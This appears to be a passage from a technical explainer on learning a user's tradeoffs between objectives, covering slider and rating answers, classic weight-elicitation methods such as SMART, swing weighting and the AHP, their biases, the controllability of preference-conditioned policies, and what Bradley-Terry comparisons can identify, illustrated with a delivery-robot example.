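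Even so, one slider answer may not determine w, because δ also depends on w. If the system knows that α is 1, the weights 0.5 and 0.833 both fit the answer. The owner's preference for B over A rules out 0.833. If α is unknown, two slider answers are enough. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 cancels αδ and gives the same equation as the three ratings, with the solution w = 0.5.

A slider set to either end gives only an inequality, because the true difference could be larger than the slider can show. This is still more informative than a plain choice, since the difference must be at least αδ instead of just above zero. Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst estimate consistent with the slider answers is never further off than the worst one consistent with plain choices.

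Users can't place a slider exactly, so the model adds a normal error and rounds the result to the nearest available position. Based on pilot tests, the researchers set the standard deviation of this error to 0.35, which is large. Suppose αδ is already known to be 0.125. An answer of 0.4 about B and C, plus or minus 0.35, then places w between 0.41 and 0.59. The researchers suspect that such a large standard deviation means their model doesn't describe people accurately.

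#### Results with simulated and real users

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider with simulated users in a driving task with ten features. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the learned weights point in exactly the same direction as the true ones. The alternative was a pairwise comparison with an "about equal" answer. After 20 questions, the slider had raised alignment for all three ways of choosing questions:

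| How the system chose questions | Comparison | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Largest possible regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The simulated users answered "about equal" whenever they would have moved the slider less than halfway towards either end. By that rule, the robot's owner, with α at 1, would call B and C about equal. The rule discards a lot of information, although comparisons without the middle answer did slightly worse still. The simulated errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1, less than a third of the figure for real people.

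The system's chosen behaviour improved less than the weights did. With information gain, the system already earned 97% of the best possible reward using comparisons, and the slider raised this to 100%. As in the robot example, it didn't need exact weights to choose well.

Two user studies followed, with 18 and 14 participants. Participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink the way they preferred. The videos of the robot differed in five respects, including the choice of drink, the robot's speed, and whether it moved the drink over or behind a pan. Participants first wrote down their preferences on each point to help them stay consistent, then answered ten questions in each format.

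The system predicted people's later answers significantly better after learning from slider answers, whether the questions were chosen at random or by information gain. But the later questions also used a slider, which may have favoured the version already trained on each person's slider answers.

People didn't like the behaviour the robot learned from the slider significantly more than the behaviour it learned from comparisons. They slightly preferred the comparison results when questions were random, and the slider results when questions were chosen by information gain. They found the slider harder to use and didn't rate it as significantly more expressive. Wilde and colleagues think the gain in learning is worth the small loss in ease, and that more complex tasks might reveal a difference in behaviour. For a user who only wants one good policy, these studies give little reason to use a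 slider.

### Inferring strength without asking

A system might avoid this extra work by inferring the strength of a preference from other evidence, such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when they have a clear favourite. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) presents a method that uses such evidence. Suppose the robot's owner takes two seconds to choose B over A, three seconds to choose B over C, and five seconds to choose A over D. The method orders these preferences from strongest to weakest and searches for utilities whose differences follow the same order.

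The method ranks comparisons by how quickly they were answered, without assuming that an answer given twice as fast means a preference twice as strong. Because some people are slower than others, it ranks comparisons only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to each group's ranking of comparisons. At the bottom of each ranking, it adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero, which pushes the model to give the chosen option in every real comparison the higher utility.

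In simulations where response times did reflect strength, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry learning with only 61 to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on real judgments of text written by language models. The data came from 227 crowd workers, with four judgments for each pair of texts. They tested three clues and measured how much each improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models:

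- Agreement between the four judgments raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points.
- The workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response times didn't help. The workers had also answered other questions about each pair, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength.

Agreement between people was the clue that worked best, but it is the least useful for a single user, because the robot's owner has no one else's answers to be compared with. Also, a preference that many people share may still be weak in each of them. The system could ask the owner the same question several times and see how often the answer changes, but that would take more of the owner's time than a slider.

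The poor result for stated strength may be partly due to how the researchers used it. With only two labels, the method can rank a "clear" preference above a "slight" one, but it can't order two clear preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues also consider such labels noisy. A slider gives finer answers, but people have difficulty placing it accurately, which suggests that its answers are noisy too.

### Do people have such a scale?

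Asking for numbers may impose a scale that people don't have. The robot's owner may be sure that B is better than both A and C, yet find it meaningless to ask whether they prefer B to A twice as strongly as B to C. Even error-free choices can't show this, because squaring every utility would leave the choices unchanged but alter the ratios between utility differences.

One reply is that the user doesn't need to give numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing which of any two preferences is stronger is enough to determine the utility function, except for its zero point and unit. The owner's three response times are an example. If the preference for B over A is stronger than the one for B over C, which is in turn stronger than the one for A over D, then w must be between 0.484 and 0.524. With a full ranking, the range extends to 0.545.

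This reply still assumes that the owner can tell which of two preferences is stronger, and that the answer reflects differences in a weighted sum. Some questions can be answered without judging strength. If B beats A by more than it beats C, then C is better than A, so the owner could simply compare A and C. But the owner does have to judge strength to say whether B beats C by more than A beats D.

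Mistakes about strength may also do little harm if the user only wants one policy. Suppose the owner can't judge strength at all and puts the slider in the same place when comparing B with A and B with C. The system then calculates w as 0.545 instead of 0.5, but it still chooses B, because both answers favour B.

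## Asking for the weights directly

The user can say how much each objective matters instead of judging policies. The robot's owner might give speed and energy saving 50 points each, which sets w at 0.5 and selects B without any comparisons. This works only if what the owner means by a weight matches how the system uses it.

### What a weight measures

People readily say that one goal is more important than another, but it can be hard to tell what they mean. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. This person still wouldn't take an otherwise worse job that pays only 10 Finnish marks more, because the difference in salary is so small.

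In a linear utility, an objective's weight measures how much it is worth to move that objective from the worst to the best level on its scale, relative to moving each of the other objectives from worst to best. The weight therefore depends on where the scales begin and end.

Suppose engineers make the robot's energy scale three times as wide, so that it also fits a larger model. The four policies behave as before, but their energy scores fall to a third of their old values. Moving from the bottom to the top of the new scale saves three times as much energy, so it is worth three times as much to the owner. Weights of 50 to 50 on the old scale become 25 to 75 on the new one, with energy at 75.

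| Policy | Speed | New energy score | Utility with 50 to 50 | Utility with 25 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.483 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.208 | 0.263 |

An owner who still says "equal weights" now gets A, because the system treats them like someone whose w was 0.75 on the old scale. The system can't detect the mistake from the answer, since some owners actually have those preferences.

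### Five ways to ask

Decision analysts developed several procedures for eliciting weights long before anyone applied them to learned policies. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) compares five of them.

The simplest format is point allocation. The user splits 100 points among the objectives, or gives each one any number they like, and the system divides each number by the total to get the weights.

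In SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, the user ranks the objectives by how important it is to move each one from its worst level to its best. The user then gives the least important change 10 points and each of the others 10 or more, in proportion to its importance.

In swing weighting, the user imagines a policy with the worst level on every objective and says which objective they would raise to its best level first. That change gets 100 points, and the user scores the other changes relative to it. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls swing weighting the critical element of such an analysis, because it accounts for how far apart the best and worst options are.

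The robot's policies range from 0.1 to 0.9 on speed and from 0.2 to 0.95 on energy saving, so the owner imagines a policy with scores of (0.1, 0.2). Raising speed to 0.9 would add 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the owner's utility, and raising energy saving to 0.95 would add 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The owner therefore gives speed 100 points and energy saving 94. To get back to weights on the original 0-to-1 scales, the system divides each number of points by the size of the change:

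100 / 0.8 = 125 for speed, and 94 / 0.75 = 125.3 for energy saving.

These are almost equal, so w is 0.5. The owner doesn't need to be this precise, because any number from 47 to 100 for energy saving would still select B.

The points depend on which policies are available. Without D, speed would range only from 0.4 to 0.9 and energy saving from 0.2 to 0.8. The same owner would then give energy saving 100 points and speed 83, although their preferences haven't changed.

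The tradeoff method asks for no points at all. The user compares two imaginary policies that differ on two objectives, and adjusts one score until the policies are equally good. For example, the system might set D's scores of (0.1, 0.95) against a policy with an energy score of 0.2 and ask how fast that policy would have to be. The owner says 0.85, which gives

0.85w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.1w + 0.95(1 − w),

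so w is 0.5. The system has to choose the adjustable score carefully. If it had asked how much energy a policy with a speed of 0.1 must save to match A, the answer would have been 1.0, above the highest score of any policy. With k objectives, k − 1 such answers are enough. The method also needs to know how utility changes between the two ends of each scale, whereas swing weighting uses only the ends.

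In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the user compares two objectives at a time and says which is more important. The user then rates the difference on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means "equally important", 3 "slightly more important", 5 "strongly", 7 "very strongly" and 9 "extremely". The system treats this number as the ratio of the two weights.

With more than two objectives, the AHP asks about every pair, and the answers may not fit together. If speed is 3 times as important as energy saving, and energy saving is 5 times as important as quietness, speed should be 15 times as important as quietness, but the scale stops at 9. The method arranges the ratios in a table and calculates the weights from its largest eigenvalue, λ. When n objectives have perfectly consistent ratios, λ equals n. The consistency index is

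(λ − n) / (n − 1),

and dividing it by the average for randomly filled tables gives the consistency ratio. Analysts usually ask people to revise their answers when this ratio exceeds 0.1.

The AHP's whole-number ratios leave large gaps between the possible weights near 0.5. With two objectives, ratios of 1, 2 and 3 give weights of 0.5, 0.667 and 0.75, while ratios of 8 and 9 give 0.889 and 0.9. A "balanced" scale keeps the same words but spaces the weights evenly. If the robot's owner calls speed slightly more important, the standard scale sets w at 0.75, which selects A, while the balanced scale uses a ratio of 1.5, which sets w at 0.6 and selects B.

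### One person, five sets of weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested the procedures on 407 people, most of them students, in an early internet experiment. Each person thought of three jobs they might take, chose two to five objectives such as salary, and scored each job on those objectives. Participants then used all five procedures in random order. The task took about 30 minutes on average.

All the procedures gave the same best job for 69% of people and the same full ranking for 56%. But with only three jobs, one may be so much better than the others that the weights hardly matter. Agreement would probably be lower on a Pareto front with 75 policies, where many options are nearly as good as their neighbours.

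The weights themselves differed more. The table shows the average ratio between the weights of the two most important objectives, as a range across four groups of participants. The last two columns show what would happen if the robot's owner gave that ratio in favour of speed.

| Procedure | Average ratio | w | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHP, standard scale | 3.76 to 3.93 | 0.79 to 0.80 | A |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17 to 2.44 | 0.68 to 0.71 | A |
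| SMART | 1.46 to 1.83 | 0.59 to 0.65 | B |
| Tradeoff method | 1.36 to 1.56 | 0.58 to 0.61 | B |
| Point allocation | 1.31 to 1.62 | 0.57 to 0.62 | B |
| Swing weighting | 1.23 to 1.45 | 0.55 to 0.59 | B |

The ratios from point allocation, swing weighting and the tradeoff method did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the three methods measure the same thing, but averages can also be similar when individuals' answers differ between methods in opposite directions and the differences cancel out.

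#### A limited set of numbers

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think the weights differ because people choose their answers from a small set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. In point allocation, 35% used only multiples of ten and another 33% used only whole numbers from 1 to 10.

This habit makes the weights depend on how many objectives there are. Someone might give two objectives 100 and 80 points, then give a third 50. The ratio between the highest and lowest weights rises from 1.25 to 2, although the person was only continuing down the scale in round numbers. In the experiment, the average ratio rose from 2.8 with two objectives to 6.2 with five in SMART, and from 2.3 to 3.5 in swing weighting.

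The AHP answers support the same conclusion. People chose "strongly more important" 22% of the time on the standard scale, where it meant a ratio of 5, and 18% of the time on the balanced scale, where it meant a ratio of 2.33. They seem to have chosen by the wording and ignored the numbers beside it.

If so, a user's points may show little more than how they rank the objectives. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also calculated weights from the ranking alone. These weights gave the same best job as each of the four other procedures for 76 to 78% of people. Any two of those four agreed for 80 to 86%, so the numbers people gave added only a little to the ranking.

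#### Contradictory answers

The experiment added extra questions to the tradeoff method, as the AHP does, to check whether people's answers were consistent. On an index where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means none, the tradeoff answers averaged 0.15 with three objectives and 0.29 with five. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all of them had said that every objective was equally important.

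Another 35 people adjusted a score all the way down to its worst level. For example, someone might answer that the highest salary with the worst career prospects is no better than the lowest salary with the worst prospects. That gives salary a weight of zero, which few job seekers can have meant. Some participants complained that the tradeoff questions were difficult and asked for examples.

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked 200 people to weight objectives for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They compared direct ratios, swing weighting, the tradeoff method and "pricing out", in which people put a monetary value on changes in each objective. The tradeoff method was the least consistent. Ratios and swing weighting were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other,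 while pricing out gave very different weights from the rest.

But pricing out produced the weights closest to those of managers at the Department of Energy, and the researchers doubted the usefulness of ratios and swing weighting because the weights from those methods matched the managers' poorly. They recommended using the tradeoff method together with pricing out, with an analyst helping people to resolve contradictions. Agreement with experts is a reasonable test for a public decision that depends on technical knowledge, but a poor one for the robot's owner, who may have different preferences from the engineers without being wrong.

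### Biases in stated weights

#### Ignoring the range

The stretched energy scale is a problem because people adjust their weights to match it too little or not at all. Fischer (1995) varied the gap between the best and worst outcomes in two experiments, reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Direct statements of importance did not change. Weights from swing weighting and the tradeoff method moved in the right direction, but by less than they should have.

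Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little when attribute ranges changed. The adjustments fell further short when people stated ratios than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression, which doesn't require people to state them. This favours questions about whole policies, where people see the outcomes and don't have to think about the ends of a scale.

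A partial adjustment may still be enough. On the robot's stretched scale, the correct number for energy saving is 75 points out of 100, but any owner who gives it between 60 and 82 gets B. An owner who still answers "50 to 50" gets A.

Showing people the range may not help if they ignore it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to some AHP users and not to others, and the two groups' weights did not differ. However, every participant saw the ranges in the other four procedures, so those who didn't see them during AHP may have remembered them.

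#### Spreading points too evenly

Equalising bias, the tendency to give all objectives similar weights, matters most when someone changes the list of objectives. Suppose the engineers split energy saving into energy for driving and energy for carrying loads, and each policy scores the same on both as it did on energy saving. An owner who now gives all three objectives equal weight has moved w from 0.5 to 0.333. At that weight, C and D tie for best, replacing B.

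Researchers call this effect splitting bias. Pöyhönen warns that much of the evidence comes from averages over large groups, which can hide what individuals do. In her experiments, splitting an objective lowered the total weight of its parts for some people and raised it for others, so a system can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

#### Starting from 10 or from 100

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. SMART starts at 10 points and swing weighting at 100, so the same person can give very different answers to each. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) gives the example of someone who assigns four objectives 10, 20, 35 and 70 points in SMART, and 50, 70, 80 and 100 in swing weighting. The top objective gets 52% of the weight under SMART and 33% under swing weighting.

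They then asked 146 university students in Tehran to weight four objectives for choosing a form of public transport. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important objectives in both SMART and swing weighting, the differences were smaller but in the same direction. The most important objective got an average weight of 0.420 with SMART and 0.362 with swing weighting, and the least important got 0.068 with SMART and 0.128 with swing weighting.

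Rezaei and colleagues argue that both procedures make weights too equal, because people who start at 10 don't go high enough for the important objectives and people who start at 100 don't go low enough for the unimportant ones. As a remedy, they propose the best-worst method, which Rezaei had introduced earlier. The user compares the most important objective with all the others, then compares all the others with the least important one, so that the two anchors bias the weights in opposite directions. Among the 84 students whose most and least important objectives were the same in all three procedures, the top objective's weight averaged 0.555 with the best-worst method, well above its average with the other two.

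Nobody knows the students' true weights, so we can't tell whether a larger spread is more accurate. The best-worst method also uses ratios from 1 to 9, the scale that produced the largest spreads in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment. The method's results could therefore be due to the scale as much as to removing a bias.

Anchoring can occur even when the user gives no points. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about choosing an apartment based on three objectives. The tradeoff method pairs one reference objective with each of the others, and the weights depended significantly on whether the reference was the most or the least important objective. Using both as references reduced the effect.

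### Weights as controls for a learned policy

These experiments gave people a fixed list of options, and the weights only had to rank them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the weights often go straight into a neural network that produces the behaviour. This creates two further difficulties, even when the user's weights are perfect.

No weights select a policy in a dent in the Pareto front, such as the balanced one from the first example, which scores (0.62, 0.64). An owner who wants that policy could still choose it in a comparison or describe it with targets and hard limits. Some other policies can be selected but are easy to miss. A slider that sets w selects policy C along only a fifteenth of its length, and most small movements don't change which policy is selected.

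Second, the network may not follow the weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines controllability as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the intended changes in behaviour. It shows that the usual ways of scoring these systems can fail to detect a complete lack of controllability.

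#### Measuring controllability

One common score is expected utility. It takes all the policies that a system produced, picks the best one for each weight vector, and averages the results:

E_w [ max over V of (w · V) ].

This score assumes that someone picks the best policy for the owner. A network might produce policy A when the owner asks for energy saving and policy D when the owner asks for speed, yet get the same score as a network that does the opposite. Hypervolume, another common score, measures how much of the space of possible returns the policies dominate. It also does not depend on which weights produced which policy.

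De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead run the network with many weight vectors. For each objective, they calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between its weight and the return it earned. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always brought a lower return. Suppose the robot moves at speeds of 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 as the owner raises w in four steps. The second and third speeds are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.8.

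The experiments used three computer games to test one agent that receives the weights as an input and two that don't. Each test used 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. The table gives ρ for the agent that received the weights.

| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, dropping pieces quickly 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
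| Multiplayer battle game | Experience points 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

In Tetris, the agent responded well to all three weights. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses made the agent earn less from them, and the researchers suspect a fault in the reward design. In the battle game, the weight on towers had almost no effect.

The usual scores barely showed this. In Snake and the battle game, an agent that couldn't receive weights had higher expected utility and hypervolume than the one that could. The agent without weights had learned to play better, which those scores are meant to detect, but a user would have had no control over it.

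A high ρ is not enough either, because ρ would be 1 even for a robot whose speed rose by a barely noticeable amount at each step. With three or more objectives, ρ can also be below 1 for a perfect agent, since the return on speed depends on both the weight for speed and how the remaining weight is divided among the other objectives.

Engineers can work around a poorly controlled network by running it at many settings and recording the value vector for each. The system can then use the setting with the highest utility under the user's stated weights, even if that setting doesn't match those weights. This doesn't help if the network behaves the same way at every setting.

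#### A slider for generated images

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes weights from the user while it is running. It works with existing models that generate images, edit them or make videos. The user might set the balance between a photorealistic picture and a sketch, or between following an editing instruction and preserving the original photograph.

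During training, the system draws random weights for each prompt and generates a group of images with those weights as an input. A separate reward model scores the images on each objective. The system then standardises each score within the group,

(score − group average) / group standard deviation,

calculates a separate training loss for each objective, and only then combines the losses using the weights.

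Standardising addresses the problem seen with the robot's stretched energy scale. If one reward varies far more than another, it dominates a simple weighted sum whatever the weights are. When Golan and colleagues combined the rewards at the start instead, a 50/50 setting produced nearly photorealistic images rather than a blend. They also tried a non-linear combination of the losses that focuses on whichever objective is doing worst, but it jumped between the two extremes too.

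In the version that keeps the losses separate, images became more sketch-like and less photorealistic as the weight on sketching increased. Across 21 evenly spaced settings, that weight had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the sketch score and −1.00 with the photorealism score. The images also changed fairly evenly between settings. In a coarser test, the largest jump between neighbouring settings on a measure of visual difference was 0.53, compared with 0.67 for models trained separately at each setting. Training one adjustable model for two objectives took about 4% longer than training a single fixed one.

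Automatic scoring models produced these results, so the results don't show whether people can find the balance they have in mind. The slider's numbers are also hard to interpret, because a weight of 0.5 refers to standard deviations within a group of generated images, which users can't picture. People will probably move the slider until the image looks right, rather than use it to state what matters to them.

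### Changing the weights after seeing the result

Moving a control until the result looks right avoids many of the problems with stated weights. The robot's owner might start with 70 to 30 in favour of speed and get A. After a day of flat batteries, they move to 60 to 40 and get B. The owner doesn't need to understand the energy scale, because they are reacting to the robot's behaviour. But each try takes time, and the method fails if changing a weight shifts the network's behaviour in the wrong direction or has no effect.

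Pöyhönen argues that this kind of revision should be a normal part of weighting, and that how analysts use a procedure matters more than which one they choose. Her small experiments suggested that people's biases shrink as they learn what the weights mean, though she calls the results very preliminary. She and Hämäläinen also advise using more than one procedure, since differences between the resulting weights show users what to reconsider.

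Users can also give a range instead of a single number, an approach that Pöyhönen calls preference programming. The system asks further questions to narrow the range only until one option is clearly best. If the robot's owner says that speed is between 1 and 1.5 times as important as energy saving, w is between 0.5 and 0.6. B is best throughout that range, so the system can stop asking. This suits people who would otherwise pick a round number and imply more precision than they intended.

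Stated weights are quick to collect because the number of answers depends on the number of objectives, not the number of policies. Point allocation needs 11 numbers for the 11 objectives in the Amsterdam traffic problem, whether there are 75 settings or 75,000. The AHP would need 55 comparisons. If the scales stay fixed, the same weights apply to policies the system learns later.

Directly stated weights are also easy to inspect. A city council can publish the weights behind a traffic plan, and a resident who objects can point to the one they would change and see which setting would then score highest. A model fitted to twenty comparisons also has weights, but the system inferred them and nobody chose them.

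Ishizaka and Siraj (2018), in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, tested how people respond to recommendations based on weights. They asked 145 university students and staff to rank five campus coffee shops, use one of three software tools, and then rank the shops again. The tools used SMART, the AHP and MACBETH. MACBETH asks for verbal comparisons and gives no result if they conflict. Participants could win a £10 voucher for a shop near the top of their ranking or the tool's, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

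The final ranking was closer to the tool's ranking in 73 cases and to the person's first attempt in 38. Most people found the software easy to use with the AHP (44 of 50) and SMART (37 of 50), but only 18 of 45 did with MACBETH. Only 8 of the 45 AHP users who reported their consistency ratio met the usual limit of 0.1. Those who exceeded it were about as likely to benefit from the tool as those who met it.

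Ishizaka and Siraj counted a tool as helpful when people moved towards its ranking. But people might move towards any ranking a computer gives them, and the researchers suggest testing this with software that ranks the shops at random.

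## What answers in each format can and cannot determine

Some uncertainty about a user's utility remains no matter how many questions they answer. For example, if every policy became ten times as valuable to the robot's owner, they would still choose B over C, and no comparison would reveal the change. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited answers in a given format would determine it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to judge whether such gaps matter. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The uncertainty is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same decision. The same test works for utility functions.

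### What each format leaves open

Error-free comparisons depend only on the order of the utilities, so any increasing transformation, such as doubling or cubing every utility, leaves all the answers unchanged. The same is true of rankings and groupings, and a grouping also does not determine the order within each class.

Assuming a linear utility removes most of this freedom, because the cube of a weighted sum is generally not a weighted sum. The answers still can't determine the scale of the weights, but weights of (1, 1) and (5, 5) put all policies in the same order, so the weights can be made to sum to one without changing that order. The answers also can't determine where the weights lie between the nearest cuts, and that range depends on the policies shown.

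Ratings add information about distances only if the system knows or can learn the user's private scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an answer scored 1 out of 5 on an ordinary rating scale isn't necessarily a fifth as good as one scored 5.

The table assumes unlimited answers about the robot's four policies. Its last column also assumes that utility is linear.

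| Format | Changes in utility that no answer would reveal | Possible values of w |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons or rankings | Any increasing transformation | 0.484 to 0.545 |
| Error-free grouping (B, then C, then A and D) | Any increasing transformation, or a new order within a class | 0.4 to 0.545 |
| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors | Adding a constant, and rescaling if β is unknown | 0.5 |
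| Exact ratings, unknown increasing scale | Any increasing transformation | 0.484 to 0.545 |
| Exact ratings, known scale | None | 0.5 |
| Slider answers | Adding a constant or rescaling | 0.5 |
| Choices between gambles | Adding a constant or rescaling | 0.5 |
| Direct weight statement | Any departure from a weighted sum | 0.5 |

### When no weights fit

A direct weight statement can't reveal that the linear form is wrong, because the question assumes it. For example, the owner who judges a policy by its weaker score might reasonably answer "equal" when asked for weights, and the system would choose B. But if the robot has also learned the balanced policy with scores of (0.62, 0.64), the owner would prefer it.

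Two comparisons can show that a linear utility does not fit this owner's preferences. The owner prefers the balanced policy to both B and C. Under a linear utility, preferring it to B requires w to be below 0.333 and preferring it to C requires w to be above 0.421, so no weight fits both answers.

A system that allows for errors may still miss this. With β at 20, an owner with linear utility and a weight of 0.5 would pick the balanced policy over policy B 40% of the time, so a single such answer could be a random error. The system has to repeat the question and check whether any weight explains the results.

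Some users may have no single utility. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets them answer "incomparable" when objectives conflict, which is distinct from "about equal". In its model, "incomparable" is the most likely answer when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another, and a clear preference requires one option to be much better on every objective. The answers can then reveal a separate utility for each objective.

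This is less useful for choosing from a Pareto front, where every pair of policies involves a conflict. If the owner called all six pairs incomparable, their answers would give no information about the tradeoff they want. But forcing them to choose could be worse, because if they tossed a coin each time they compared A and B, a Bradley-Terry system would eventually rate the two as equally good and set w at 0.667.

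### Learning strength from contradictions

People who sometimes contradict themselves can reveal more than people who never do. With β at 20, the robot's owner picks B over C 73% of the time and B over A 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the difference in utility:

log(P(1) / P(2)) = β(u₁ − u₂).

The two logarithms are 1 and 2, so B's lead over A is twice its lead over C. The exact ratings gave the same equation, and its solution is w = 0.5. An owner who never erred would pick B every time in both comparisons, which would leave the sizes of the gaps unknown. Skalse and colleagues stress that learning these sizes from errors depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that many other kinds of error don't provide this information.

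Suppose instead that the owner slips in 10% of all comparisons, whether the policies are close or far apart. The system repeatedly asks "B or C?" and "C or D?", and the owner gives the right answer 90% of the time to each. A Bradley-Terry system infers that the two gaps are equal:

0.5w − 0.2 = 0.45w − 0.15.

The wrong error model gives w = 1, so the system runs A, which this owner likes less than either B or C. The majority answers alone would have correctly shown that w is above 0.4, though not its exact value.

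#### Checking the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a condition that can detect this. The Bradley-Terry model fits a set of choice probabilities exactly when each option has a positive score and the odds between any two options equal the ratio of their scores. The odds of B against D must therefore equal the odds of B against C times the odds of C against D. For the owner who slips 10% of the time on every question, those odds would have to be 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, but they are actually 9 to 1. Asking "B or D?" many times would reveal the mismatch.

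Unless a system checks whether its data violate the Bradley-Terry model, it will fit the model without any warning. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the data do violate it, fitting the model with unlimited data finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, where pairs that appear more often count more. The result therefore depends on which questions the system asked. If it had asked "B or C?" and "A or C?" instead, the same 10% error rate would have led to the correct weight of 0.5.

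In a further test on artificial data, the predicted choice probabilities after 131,072 comparisons were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data violated the model and 2.8 when the data fitted it. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but only because the researchers had designed the violation to leave that target unchanged, which real violations are not guaranteed to do.

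Even data that pass the check may not measure utility. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance. The odds of choosing one answer over another may reflect how easy the difference is to see, rather than how much it matters. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, so nobody can observe these odds directly.

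They propose asking instead how much someone would pay for the improvement, and they collected over 25,000 such judgments from five people. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, although a test of predicting amounts naturally favours the model trained on them. They also argue that the amounts don't follow the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model implies, but this is weaker evidence because that curve describes repeated errors about one pair, whereas the amounts come from thousands of different pairs.

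#### Can a majority be wrong?

Without some assumption about errors, choices cannot establish even which of two options someone prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that someone can choose one option more than half the time and still prefer the other. Suppose B's utility is 0.1 higher than A's on average, but the owner's impression of the difference varies. A seems better by 0.05 on 60% of occasions, and B seems better by 0.325 on the other 40%. The owner then picks A 60% of the time.

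They propose using response times to avoid such mistakes, assuming that people decide faster when the difference seems larger. If the owner picks A more often, the system concludes that A is at least as good only if, within every time limit, the owner chose A at least as often as B. Here the quickest answers are all for B, so the system draws no conclusion. The assumption may not hold outside controlled conditions, and response times didn't help Kaufmann and colleagues with their crowd workers' judgments.

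Answers can also contradict each other because they come from different people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bradley-Terry learning on such answers orders options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three people share the robot. Two have a weight of 0.7 and rank the policies A, B, C, D, while the third has a weight of 0.35 and ranks them C, D, B, A. A wins with 6 points, while B and C get 5 each. But B has the highest average utility, 0.66 compared with 0.61 for A, because the first two people only slightly prefer A to B and the third strongly dislikes A.

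### Ranking the objectives

Users often say which objectives matter most without giving numbers, for instance by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, study systems that treat such requests as rankings of the objectives. They use the Plackett-Luce model, with each objective's strength equal to the exponential of its weight. Their weights don't have to sum to one. For the robot, with weights c₁ on speed and c₂ on energy saving,

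P(speed first) = exp(c₁) / (exp(c₁) + exp(c₂)).

Adding the same number to both weights multiplies every term by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. The choice of policy can change, however:

| Weights | Probability of ranking speed first | Utility of A | Utility of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| (3, 2) | 0.73 | 3.1 | 3.3 | B |

A system that receives only rankings can't distinguish these two owners, so it must treat them alike. The second owner loses 0.2 units of utility per delivery when the system runs A, and the first owner loses 0.2 when it runs B. However the system divides deliveries between the policies, at least one owner loses an average of 0.1 or more per delivery, which adds up to at least 100 units over a thousand deliveries.

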